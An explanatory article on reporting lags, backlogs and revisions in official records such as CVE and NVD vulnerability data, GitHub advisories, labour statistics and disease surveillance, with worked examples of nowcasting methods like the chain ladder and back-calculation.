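# Reading AI's effects from late official records: security advisories, incident filings and economic statistics

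## How an event becomes a number in an official record

Official records are counts and files that public bodies, or companies under a legal duty, keep in a fixed form. Examples include catalogues of known software flaws, monthly counts of people on company payrolls, and the reports that firms must send to regulators after accidents. People who study the effects of artificial intelligence use these records because AI can help to find flaws, do paid work and contribute to accidents, and those effects should eventually appear there. They appear late because someone has to notice an event, and an analyst or a program has to process the report, before it becomes an entry. That can take hours or years, and the compilers often revise the figure after they publish it.

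Forecasters, meaning people who put probabilities on future events, sometimes in tournaments or prediction markets, use these records anyway. Anyone can look them up, and the compilers define what counts in advance, so nobody can change the definition afterwards to suit an outcome. People who write forecasting questions therefore often use an official figure to settle them. The forecaster then has to estimate both what is happening and what the record will show, which may differ.

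### One flaw and its dates

Software flaws are a good example because their records are public and carry many dates. The central list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme, and most of its funding comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many are software vendors covering their own products, and others are open-source projects, research firms or national response teams.

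Suppose a small open-source project maintains a library for unpacking compressed files, and US federal agencies use it. One release contains a bug that lets an attacker take over a computer with a doctored file. The case is invented, but its stages follow the real procedures.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Where the date appears |
|---|---|---|
| It happens: the faulty release goes out | 9 January | The project's version history |
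| Someone notices: a researcher finds the flaw | 2 March | Nowhere, unless the researcher writes it up |
| Someone reports it to the project | 4 March | Private email |
| A CNA reserves a CVE identifier | 6 March | The record's "reserved" date |
| The project releases a fix and a security advisory (a public notice of the flaw) | 20 April | The advisory |
| The CNA publishes the CVE record | 21 April | The record's "published" date |
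| Government analysts finish reviewing the record | 3 June | The US National Vulnerability Database |
| The CNA corrects the list of affected versions | 25 June | The record's "updated" date |

The event date is the day something happened, and the publication date is the day it appeared in the public record. The time between them is the reporting lag. For the invented flaw, the publication date is clear, but the event date depends on the question. Someone studying how carefully people write code would count from 9 January and get a lag of 102 days, while someone studying how fast researchers find flaws would count from 2 March and get 50 days.

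The choice of starting date matters just as much with real data. GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps its own database of security advisories and reviews some of them. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found a median of 0.84 days between publication and review for advisories imported from the US government's database after June 2022. For a smaller set, measured from the release of the fix, the median was about 28 days.

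Much of the wait before publication is deliberate. Researchers and vendors commonly agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody announces the flaw while the vendor prepares a fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set no limit on that period. Under these rules, a CNA should publish its record within 24 hours of public disclosure and must do so within 72, so it can meet every deadline and still publish months after the discovery. The length of the wait varies. CVE-2025-7981, a flaw in a design program, was reserved on 21 July 2025 and published on 17 September, according to *CWE 457*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre. CVE-2026-23837, a flaw in a video application, went from reserved to published in three days in January 2026, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Neither reserved date is the discovery date, but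 each is closer to it than the published date is.

Some CNAs also miss the deadline. A user complained on the bug tracker of the programming language Ruby that the CVE site still had no public information on a flaw more than a month after the project fixed and announced it in March 2026. A maintainer replied that the project had recently switched its CNA from MITRE to GitHub. MITRE used to update the records without being asked once Ruby posted an advisory, but GitHub perhaps did not.

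After publication, the record joins a second queue at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NVD copies in CVE records, typically within an hour. Its staff then enrich some of them, which means adding a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. A second experienced analyst checks the result, according to the NVD. How long enrichment takes depends on the flaw, the information available and how many other records arrived around the same time.

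A backlog consists of reports that someone has received but not yet processed. It grows at the bottleneck, the stage whose capacity limits how many reports get through. For vulnerability databases the bottleneck is usually people. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists the time needed for analysis, which translates into team size, as one of the two biggest hurdles such a database faces. NIST (2026) reports that the NVD has had a significant backlog since early 2024 and that its staff have been unable to clear it, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

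### The date on the chart

Published charts of CVEs usually count them by publication date. Epoch AI's public dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities*, for example, uses publication dates, not discovery dates. On such a chart, a flaw introduced by January, found in March and published in April counts toward April. Under the CVE Program's rules, the year in a CVE identifier may be the year in which someone reserved the identifier, disclosed the flaw or published the record, so a count of "2025 CVEs" by label differs from a count of CVEs published in 2025. Publication dates can also be wrong. MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication timestamps in 87% of its recent records and plans to retire the responsible legacy system in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*).

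A chart by event date would fit most questions better, but its newest bars look low even when nothing has fallen, because reports of some recent events have not yet arrived. This is called right truncation. For example, a chart of flaws by discovery date drawn on 31 March would lack the invented flaw and every other March discovery still under embargo. The March bar would be taller if the chart were redrawn at the end of April. Ordering by publication date avoids most of this effect, but each bar then mixes events from many different months.

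The last step is revision, in which CNAs can correct a published record, split it in two, merge it with another or reject it. Rejection after publication is rare. Among roughly 40,000 CVE records with a 2025 label, runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 85 that CNAs had rejected after publication and 1,545 rejected before it. Other corrections are harder to track. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 framework from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that proposes measuring how often records need correcting after publication but sets no target. In the NVD, a record that changes after enrichment gets the status "Modified After Enrichment", and according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, analysts do not routinely review it again.

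Revisions can give the same statistic several values, each the official figure when it was published. The version available on a given date is called a data vintage. For example, if a football league deducts three points from a club on Tuesday, Monday's and Wednesday's newspapers print different vintages of the league table. Anyone testing a forecasting method on past data needs the vintages that forecasters had at the time, because the final figures include information that was not yet available.

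Nowcasts and leading indicators are two ways to work around the delay. A nowcast estimates the present or very recent value of something before its full data have arrived. A teacher who has 18 essays on the due date, and knows that a tenth of the class always hands in late, can nowcast a total of 20. A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the outcome of interest does, as dark clouds come before rain. The number of private reports that software projects receive is a candidate leading indicator for published advisories, since each report has to arrive before anyone can publish an advisory based on it.

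### Four reasons a series can move

When the line on a chart of official records turns up or down, the cause is one of four things, or a mixture.

- The world changed. More of the thing itself happened: programmers shipped more faulty code, attackers broke into more networks, employers dismissed more people.
- More people looked. The stock of flaws stayed the same and a larger share of it came to light. New tools have the same effect as new people, and CISA's framework names AI-enabled tools as one source of faster discovery.
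- The rules or reporters changed. Compilers altered what counts, or a different set of organisations began to report.
- The processing speed changed. The same reports came in, and staff or software handled them faster or more slowly than before.

The third reason is a coverage change, the statisticians' term for a change in who reports or what counts that moves a series without any change in the events it measures. Linux, the open-source operating system, became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had carried back into older versions, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI notes. The totals also depend on counting rules. A CNA must assign a single identifier when a hundred products share one piece of faulty code, but should assign separate ones when each product has its own version of the mistake. If a CNA cannot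 decide, after a good-faith effort, whether something is a vulnerability, the rules lean towards assigning an identifier.

A rule change can also lower a series overnight. Since 15 April 2026 the NVD has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in a defined class of critical software. When NIST adopted these criteria, it moved every backlogged record from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The number of records awaiting enrichment would have dropped at that point without an analyst reading any of them.

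GitHub's reviews are a clear example of the fourth reason. Over the whole period that Segal and colleagues studied, advisories from the NVD waited a median of 35 days for review. For those published after June 2022, once GitHub had automated its imports and loaded the older records, the median was under a day. A monthly count of reviewed advisories would reflect that change in processing as readily as any change in software.

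The reasons can also cancel out. If the number of flaws doubles while the number of analysts stays fixed, the count of enriched records stays flat and the backlog grows. A steep rise is no easier to interpret on its own. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that published CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and any of the four reasons could have contributed.

### The records and their usual lags

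The CNAs supply the entries in the CVE list. If they follow the rules, an entry appears one to three days after a flaw is disclosed, but weeks or months after it was discovered. The NVD copies each entry almost at once but scores it much later. ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working* reports that open-source flaws in 2025 waited an average of more than six weeks between disclosure and an NVD score, and that some waited up to 50 weeks. GitHub's database is quicker but selective. By August 2025, its staff had reviewed 8.2% of the 288,604 advisories in it. The rest were awaiting review, concerned software outside the package systems that GitHub covers, or did not describe a valid flaw.

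CISA compiles a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. While the NVD includes every publicly known flaw with a CVE identifier, as CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains, the KEV includes only those that attackers have used or tried to use. CISA set it up in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within fixed periods, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and an available remedy, and CISA adds it within 24 hours of receiving that evidence, as SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* reports. The evidence can arrive late. If attackers started using the invented flaw on 12 May and a security firm told CISA on 9 June, the entry would appear on 10 June. CISA's *Known Exploited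 Vulnerabilities Catalog* also includes far older flaws, such as one in the mail program Exim whose identifier dates from 2010. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own KEV list, based on its own evidence, so the two catalogues can give different counts for the same month.

Incident filings are reports of harmful or dangerous events that a law or regulator requires from a company. The company writes the filing itself and has something to lose from what it reports. Deadlines are usually hours or days, but they are often counted from a judgement the company makes. A firm listed on a US stock exchange, for instance, has four business days to disclose a serious cyberattack after it decides that the attack is material to investors, which may be weeks after the break-in. Publication adds a further delay that the company does not control, and some regulators publish individual filings while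 others publish only summaries.

Unlike most official records, layoff notices can come before the event. Under the federal WARN Act, American employers with 100 or more workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. State governments collect the notices and often post them online, but smaller cuts don't appear in them. Payroll counts cover far more of the economy, but only after the fact. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. It usually publishes the total on the first Friday of the following month and revises it in each of the next two months. Once a year, it also adjusts the series to match tax records.

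Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about their business, including whether they use AI, and publishes the results within weeks. The lag is short, but a firm's answer depends on the wording of the question and on what the person filling in the form knows about colleagues' use of AI.

Productivity, meaning output per hour worked, takes longer to appear in official records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate about five weeks after each quarter ends, so what happened in January first appears in early May, averaged with February and March. A second estimate follows about a month later, and annual revisions can change the figure years afterwards. A forecasting question on first-quarter productivity therefore has to specify which estimate settles it, since a forecast can be right for the May figure but wrong for the June one.

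## What delay and limited capacity do to a count

A reporting lag makes an event appear on the chart later than it happened. When lags vary and events are becoming more frequent, the lag also lowers the count.

Take the flaws that appear in the record in May. Some date from April and took one month to come out, others date from March and took two, and so on. May's count is therefore a sum over earlier months, to which each month contributes its events multiplied by the share that takes exactly that long to appear. Epidemiologists use the same sum for disease. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, wrote the expected number of reported cases on day t as:

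reported(t) = Σ infections(t − d) × ρ × p(d)

Here d is the delay in days, p(d) is the probability that a report takes d days, ρ is the share of infections that ever become reported cases, and Σ is the sum over every possible delay. The probabilities p(d) make up the delay distribution, which can have a long tail. Doctors in Rio de Janeiro are supposed to report dengue fever within a week, but fewer than half of cases were reported that fast and at most 90% were reported within nine weeks, according to *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2018).

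### Steady growth with a steady delay

Suppose events double every six months, a growth rate r of 0.1155 a month (ln 2 / 6). Suppose too that every event is eventually reported, after three months on average, and that the delays are exponential, meaning that an unreported event has the same chance of being reported the next day however long ago it happened. About 63% of events are then reported within three months and 86% within six.

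Events from s months ago were fewer than today's by a factor of e^(−rs). Multiplying that factor by the probability of a delay of s months, and adding up over all values of s, gives a short formula:

published rate = current event rate × 1 / (1 + r × average delay)

With these numbers the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.3466), or about 74%. If 4,000 events are happening a month, about 2,970 are appearing in the published count. The fraction stays the same from month to month, so the published series also doubles every six months and gives the correct growth rate, but its level is about a quarter too low. If events were instead halving every six months, the published count would be 53% above the current rate.

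A published count is slow to show a change in growth. Suppose events had been steady at 1,000 a month and then began doubling every six months. After one month, events are up 12% and the published count is up less than 2%. After three months, events are at 1,414 a month and the published count is at 1,145. After six, they are at 2,000 and 1,520, and the published count is growing fast enough to double in 6.6 months, close to the true six. The count is also slow to show that growth has stopped. If events level off at 4,000 a month, it keeps rising, from 2,970 to about 3,620 three months later.

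All of this assumes that the delay stays the same, but it may not. Bastos and colleagues point out that an epidemic can shorten delays, because alert doctors and patients report sooner, or lengthen them, because an overloaded health system reports later. If the average delay in the example rose from three months to six, the published count would fall from 74% of the current rate to 59%, and growth would look slower than it was until that percentage stopped falling.

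The share ρ can change as well. Lison and colleagues note that a constant share doesn't bias estimates of how fast an infection spreads, while a slow, steady drift adds a small but continuous bias and a sudden jump adds a larger but temporary one. A new AI tool that helps researchers find a larger share of existing software flaws could cause either a drift or a jump, depending on how quickly people adopt it. Statisticians can correct for delay by estimating p(d) from past reports and scaling up the newest counts, but this doesn't correct for changes in ρ.

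### When reviewers cannot keep up

The formula assumes that a report's wait doesn't depend on how many others are waiting. That is reasonable for an embargo, but wrong when a few people have to work through a queue. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues that the queue is now what matters in software security, because AI models have made possible flaws easy to find and the bottleneck is now working out which ones are real.

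Suppose reports start at 1,000 a month and double every six months, and reviewers can process 1,500 a month, in order of arrival.

| Month | Reports arriving (monthly rate) | Reports published (monthly rate) | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 1,414 | 1,414 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1,500 | about 590 | 12 days |
| 9 | 2,828 | 1,500 | about 3,260 | 2.2 months |
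| 12 | 4,000 | 1,500 | about 8,900 | 5.9 months |

Arrivals pass 1,500 after about three and a half months, and from then on the published series is flat because processing has reached capacity. A reader who saw only the published series might conclude that growth had stopped, even though arrivals are on their way to quadrupling.

The number of reports that arrive in a month equals the number published plus the growth in the backlog, because each one is either published or waits. In the twelfth month the backlog grows by about 2,280 and reviewers publish 1,500, so about 3,780 reports must have arrived. Reviewers can easily supply both figures, and the published series alone doesn't show how many reports arrived.

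Delays measured on published reports are a poorer guide. Reports published at month 12 arrived about 2.6 months earlier, so a researcher would calculate that delay from the public record. A report that arrives at month 12 will wait more than twice as long.

Real capacity is also limited by working hours, and some reports take longer than others. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), its curators can check a well-prepared advisory within a few minutes. Other advisories name no affected versions, or name a package that could be any of several, and the curator has to search release histories. A team with 250 hours a month would get through 1,500 reports at ten minutes each. If a fifth of the reports began to need an hour, the average would rise to 20 minutes and output would fall to 750, even though the team worked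 the same hours.

Output can also fall because an old backlog runs out. GitHub published 4,101 reviewed advisories in 2025, the fewest since 2021. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* attributes the drop to staff having fewer unreviewed flaws left from before the database existed. Reviews of those older flaws fell from 2,093 in 2024 to 367 in 2025, while reviews of newly reported flaws rose by 19%.

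An apparent backlog can include many records that are not waiting to be processed. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, counted 197,609 unreviewed advisories on GitHub in September 2023 and warned that many projects might be exposed as a result. But GitHub explains that a curator has already looked at most of the advisories with that label and found that they affect no package the database covers. Most will never leave the unreviewed category, so dividing their number by the monthly output of reviewed advisories would give a meaningless waiting time.

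A swamped organisation may also start turning reports away. In October 2026 GitHub capped the number of new private reports that one account can file in a day. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, notes that the company has not published the thresholds, so since then the queue has understated demand by an amount that nobody outside can work out. Even so, Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, described researchers at the end of November as using the private channel "at record scale".

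Capacity can also drop to almost nothing for a while. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts JavaScript projects and is a CNA for them, stopped checking reports, assigning CVEs and publishing them from 17 September to 6 October 2026 because a surge of AI-assisted reports was wearing out its volunteers. It queued incoming reports and asked people to hold any that were not urgent. A chart of its CVEs by publication date should therefore show a gap and then probably a bump, both caused by the pause rather than by a change in the number of flaws.

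### The fast and slow paths at GitHub

Segal and colleagues did the fullest study of one of these queues, GitHub's advisory database. Their data include 23,563 reviewed advisories and end on 21 August 2025, before the 2026 surge.

Reviewed advisories came mainly from the NVD (15,825, about two-thirds) and from repository advisories (6,220), which a project's maintainers draft privately on GitHub and publish when ready. The study calls the repository advisory route the fast path and the NVD route the slow path. The delays below, in days, are for advisories published after June 2022, the period with automated imports. A 90th percentile of 3.0 means that GitHub reviewed nine in ten within three days.

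| Delay in days | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to review, repository advisories | 0.45 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Publication to review, NVD | 0.84 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 146 |
| Patch to review, repository advisories | 2.0 | 12 | 79 | 130 |
| Patch to review, NVD | 28 | 127 | 673 | 1,152 |

Once an advisory is in GitHub's database, the typical difference in delay between the paths is a matter of hours. The difference is much larger when measured from the release of the fix, so most of the slow path's typical delay seems to build up before GitHub has the advisory. The NVD rows also have very long tails, so their average depends heavily on a few extreme cases.

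These figures probably make the review process look faster than it is. An advisory that was still waiting in August 2025 has no review date, so it is not in the table, and advisories from that summer could appear only if GitHub had reviewed them quickly. Segal and colleagues acknowledge a possible selection bias and answer that their sample is large and varied, but a larger sample of reviewed advisories would still leave out the unreviewed ones. They also excluded about 3,500 cases, all from before April 2022, in which the recorded review came before the publication. Anyone who computes delays from MITRE's CVE records would have to deal with the wrong timestamps that Gooding reported.

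The researchers then asked whether GitHub reviews advisories in order of arrival. They sorted 4,404 advisories by the date of the fix and looked for the largest group that GitHub had reviewed in the same order. (If it reviews five advisories in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the largest such group has three members, for example 1, 3 and 4.) The largest group had 984 members, or 22%, against about 3% for a random shuffle. They read this as a strong tendency towards first come, first served. The evidence is weaker than that, because GitHub will nearly always review an advisory for a 2022 fix before one for a 2025 fix, even if it doesn't review in order of arrival. Any process with delays much shorter than the three years of data would produce a larger group than a shuffle.

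Their queueing model has two stages. Advisories arrive at random, 3.413 a day on average. A share of 47.4% goes to the NVD first, where each waits a random time that averages 167 days and does not depend on the others. Then all of them join a single line, which GitHub works through in order at an average of 3.433 a day. Queueing theory gives the average time from fix to review:

average time = 1/(3.433 − 3.413) + 0.474 × 167 ≈ 50 + 79 = 129 days

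The first term explains why waits can grow so suddenly. The wait depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, so at this capacity a queue that is 90% busy has an average wait of about three days, and one that is 99% busy has an average wait of 29 days. Delays therefore rise steeply shortly before output stops growing, which gives some warning to a forecaster who can see them. The second term shows the effect of the mix. When the researchers cut the share that goes through the NVD first from 47.4% to 10%, the average fell to 66.7 days, even though no stage worked any faster.

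The model is a doubtful description of GitHub, though. Its queue runs at 99.4% of capacity, and one extra advisory every hundred days would double the wait from 50 days to 100. The queue is so close to capacity because Segal and colleagues chose the processing rate to reproduce an observed average of 49.79 days from fix to review on the faster route. Much of that time passes before anyone publishes an advisory, and a few very slow cases pull the average up. In the model, half of all advisories spend more than 35 days in the queue alone, while the observed median from fix to review, over all sources, is 8 days.

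The researchers' check could not have caught this. In both the real and the simulated data, they compared each advisory's place in the arrival order with its place in the review order. A t-test, which tests whether two averages differ, found no difference (p = 1.0). But the gaps between the two places average zero whatever the review order, so a random shuffle would also have passed.

Events in 2026 also suggest that the team had spare capacity. In May GitHub's curators published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times the usual monthly number. A team that was 99.4% busy could hardly have done that, even with the AI research tools GitHub has given its curators. The increase still wasn't enough, because private vulnerability reports had risen from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. From mid-April GitHub was no longer consistently meeting its own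 publication targets, and a meaningful share of advisories took first about a week and then several weeks to process. The monthly count therefore set a record while the backlog grew, and May's 1,560 is best read as a lower limit on what GitHub would have published with enough staff.

### When reviewers choose what to read first

If reviewers handle reports strictly in the order they arrive, the published reports are a fair sample of those submitted, only older. Few overloaded teams work that way. GitHub now puts critical issues first and also weighs the affected project's importance, and the NVD has had its own priority list since April 2026. Prioritizing is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the published reports are no longer a fair sample of those submitted.

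In the earlier example, reviewers can handle 1,500 reports a month. If one report in five describes a serious flaw, then by month 12 they are receiving 800 serious reports and 3,200 minor ones a month. Reviewers who work in order of arrival publish 300 serious reports and 1,200 minor ones a month. Reviewers who take serious reports first publish all 800 and have time for only 700 minor ones.

The total is 1,500 either way, but the serious share is now 53%, up from 20% a year earlier. Recorded minor flaws have fallen from 800 a month to 700. The mix of reports has not changed, so a reader who inferred from these figures that flaws are getting more serious and minor mistakes are disappearing would be wrong on both counts.

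One series, published serious flaws, still rises exactly in step with arrivals, from 200 a month to 800. It keeps doing so until about month 17, when serious reports alone fill the reviewers' time. A count of only the class of reports that reviewers always get to can therefore measure growth better than the total. This requires reviewers to keep the same definition of "serious", which they have to apply before they have studied a report properly. If people who file reports learn that "critical" gets a faster answer, the class will grow for that reason alone.

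Some minor reports may never be published. All 8,900 reports waiting at month 12 are minor, and reviewers will have time for only about 2,100 more of them before serious reports take up the whole month. If growth continues, a minor report that arrives at month 12 will never come out. Bastos and colleagues call reporting delay a problem "for which the data will eventually become available", and the usual corrections rely on that, but it isn't true of these reports. A delay distribution estimated from the published minor reports would not account for the unpublished ones. Only a sample drawn from the queue could show what the waiting reports contain.

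Selection also happens without anyone setting priorities. In the data that Segal and colleagues collected, 14% of reviewed advisories had a critical severity rating, against 9% of unreviewed ones. The gap may reflect triage, or the package systems that GitHub covers may have more critical flaws. Of the projects that publish repository advisories, 69% had a written security policy, compared with 40% of the others. Because repository advisories are reviewed fastest, a forecaster who judged open-source software by the newest reviewed advisories would see a disproportionate share of well-run projects.

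Severity can affect where a report appears as well as when. In October 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, began handling flaws of low and medium severity in its public issue tracker. As Stenberg (2026) describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*, maintainers label each new claim for assessment, then record whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Claims that turn out to be ordinary bugs get their own label. Anyone can therefore count the rejected claims and see how long assessments take, which isn't possible from a list of published advisories.

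## Nowcasting: estimating what has happened but not yet been reported

Statisticians have corrected counts for late reports for decades. Insurers must set money aside for past accidents that customers have not yet claimed for, and epidemiologists want to know how many people fell ill last week before most doctors have reported their cases. Both start from the same table, which epidemiologists call the reporting triangle and actuaries call the run-off triangle.

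### Filling in the triangle by hand

In the invented triangle below, each row is the month when events happened, and each column gives the total reports received by a certain point. The date is the end of March, and every event is reported within two months.

| Month of event | By the end of that month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| February | 120 | 180 | |
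| March | 140 | | |

A chart of the latest figure in each row would show 200, 180 and 140, a fall of 30%. But January has had two more months to collect reports than March, so the comparison is unfair.

The chain ladder, actuaries' usual method, fills the empty cells by assuming that each month's reports build up in the same proportions. Over the first step, January and February together grew from 220 reports to 330, a factor of 1.5. Only January has completed the second step, from 150 to 200, a factor of 1.333. February's 180 should become 240. March's 140 should become 210 by the end of April and 280 by the end of May. The corrected series is 200, 240, 280, a rise of 40%.

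The last factor comes from a single month, and every estimate depends on it. If January had ended at 180 instead of 200, the factor would have been 1.2 and the estimate for March would have been 252.

As a formula, the chain ladder sets the expected number of reports as

reports(t, d) = λ(t) × p(d)

where λ(t) is the number of events in month t and p(d) is the share of them that people report d months later. In the example the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The share depends on d alone, so it is the same for every month. Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay*, call this a stationary reporting process.

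Suppose review slowed down in March, and only 35% of that month's events were reported by the end of the month instead of 50%. The true number of events is then 140 / 0.35 = 400, and the chain ladder's estimate of 280 is 30% too low. If review had sped up instead, so that 70% were reported, the true number would be 200. The triangle at the end of March is the same in all three cases, because 140 is the product of two unknowns, the true number of events and the share reported, and more careful arithmetic cannot separate them.

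### Bayesian nowcasts

The basic chain ladder gives one number with no margin of error. Bayesian versions start from assumptions about how counts and delays usually behave, update them with the observed cells, and simulate the empty cells many times. The spread of the simulated totals gives a range.

Bastos and colleagues built a model for Brazilian health authorities that puts the chain ladder on a log scale, so that multiplication becomes addition. The log of the expected count in a cell is a baseline plus a term for the week and a term for the delay. Each week's term is a random step away from the previous week's, so the estimate for the newest week, which has the least data, also draws on earlier weeks. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than purely random arrivals would produce.

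In April 2012, reported dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro seemed to be falling. The nowcasting model correctly showed an outbreak, though some of the final counts for the preceding weeks fell outside its 95% intervals. Over 12 weekly runs, it followed the outbreak up and then down. In the state of Paraná, the researchers tracked severe respiratory illness against a threshold of 64.6 cases a week, which marks the approach of an epidemic. By the end of week 14 of 2017, the database held 59 cases for week 13. The model put week 13 above the threshold, and the final count was 71. The official count did not cross the threshold until the end of week 16, so the model detected the crossing two weeks earlier, though this is only one crossing.

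Of the eight versions of the model compared for Paraná, the best let the delay pattern differ among the state's 22 health regions but assumed that each region's pattern stayed fixed over time. That assumption failed in the March example.

Later models let reporting delays change over time. Lison and colleagues model the chance that a case still unreported after a given number of days is reported the next day. That chance can drift from week to week and differ by weekday, so the model can estimate a slowdown in reporting from the cases already affected. They also estimate the delays, case counts and speed of transmission together. In simulated outbreaks with long delays, this avoided the bias caused by the common practice of smoothing the counts first and then estimating transmission. They saw the same differences between the two approaches in Swiss COVID-19 hospital data.

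*Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) estimates COVID-19 deaths in Brazil, where more than 90% of deaths reached the database within ten weeks. It compares its model with an established Bayesian method that holds the delay pattern fixed over the period analysed. The paper's model treats the triangle as a surface over week and delay, in which nearby cells have similar values, so the delay pattern can change over time.

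The researchers tested seven models on the data available in each of nine weeks in October and November 2020, and compared the results with the deaths recorded by the end of May 2021. Some of the simpler versions did worse than the benchmark, while the full two-dimensional version had somewhat smaller errors and fitted the past delays much more closely. However, they chose some of the model's settings by looking at the results, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

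They also asked 36 epidemiologists to estimate the true number of daily deaths on two dates from the same incomplete data. On 8 October, when deaths really were falling, the experts' median was off by 55 deaths a day and the model by 13. On 19 November, when the raw data were falling but true deaths were rising, the experts were off by 73 and the model by 72, so the model had no real advantage on the date when the raw data were most misleading. The experts' ranges were similar in width to the model's 95% intervals, but only 36% of them contained the true figure on the first date and 50% on the second.

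An outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was a clearer test of what happens when the reporting process changes. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes weekly nowcasts produced for the UK's health security agency. On 30 June 2022, a change in procedure added a day to the processing of every test, and laboratories soon stopped processing tests on Sundays. A model trained on earlier data would have assumed delays that were too short and underestimated cases on the most recent days.

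The modellers knew about both changes because they worked alongside the people who processed the data. They added a day to the older delays to match current ones. When they scored the nowcasts by swab date, the 95% intervals contained the final figure 94% of the time with this adjustment and 91% without it. The interval score, which penalises wide intervals and misses, improved from 3.44 to 3.27 (lower is better).

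They made a similar edit to the series by date of first symptoms, because staff usually entered that date about two days after they entered the case. This reduced the bias but worsened the interval score from 1.28 to 1.82, so the benefit for this series is less clear than their description of "consistently improved performance" suggests.

The series by first symptoms had a bigger problem because many symptom dates would never be reported. As cases rose, a detailed questionnaire became optional, and the share of cases with a symptom date fell from over 90% before June to about 50% by mid-July. The model first overestimated the count and then underestimated it because of the missing dates, not because delays changed. The researchers left June out of the scoring for this series, so its 94% coverage comes from a calmer period.

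Flexibility could also make the estimates much worse. One version that estimated the shape of the delay curve from the data had an interval score of about 3 × 10^17, because the upper ends of some of its intervals were absurdly high. The version with a standard curve scored 3.27.

### Working back from AIDS cases to infections

Each report in a reporting triangle has two dates, so anyone can measure the delay between them. In the 1980s, epidemiologists studying AIDS usually had only the later date. Doctors reported AIDS when patients became seriously ill, typically about ten years after infection with HIV, and few patients knew when they had caught the virus. Planners needed to know how many people were already infected, but no record contained that number.

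Back-calculation estimates past HIV infections from AIDS cases. Verbelen and colleagues, who trace the term to work by Brookmeyer and Gail in 1988, describe it as reconstructing the earlier events that must have occurred to produce the later ones, given a known distribution of delays between them. That distribution has to come from another source, such as the small group of patients whose infection dates doctors knew.

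Suppose that 10% of infected people develop AIDS in the first year after the year of infection, 20% in the second and 20% in the third. Doctors diagnose 10 cases in year 1, 40 in year 2 and 100 in year 3, and nobody was infected before year 0.

- The 10 cases in year 1 are 10% of the infections in year 0, so there were 100.
- Of the 40 cases in year 2, 20 come from those 100 people. The other 20 are 10% of the infections in year 1, so there were 200.
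- Of the 100 cases in year 3, 20 come from year 0 and 40 from year 1. The other 40 are 10% of the infections in year 2, so there were 400.

The 150 diagnoses therefore imply 700 infections, with the annual number doubling each year. Only ten more diagnoses in year 3 would raise the estimate for the latest year from 400 to 500. Infections in year 3 have not yet led to any diagnoses, so the method cannot estimate them.

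A change in the delay distorts the estimate more. If a new drug slowed the disease and only 80 people fell ill in year 3, the same arithmetic would give 200 infections in year 2, and the epidemic would seem to have levelled off. If only 50 fell ill, it would give minus 100, which is at least obviously wrong. Estimates of the real epidemic had this problem from 1987, when the drug zidovudine came into use and US health authorities widened the definition of AIDS.

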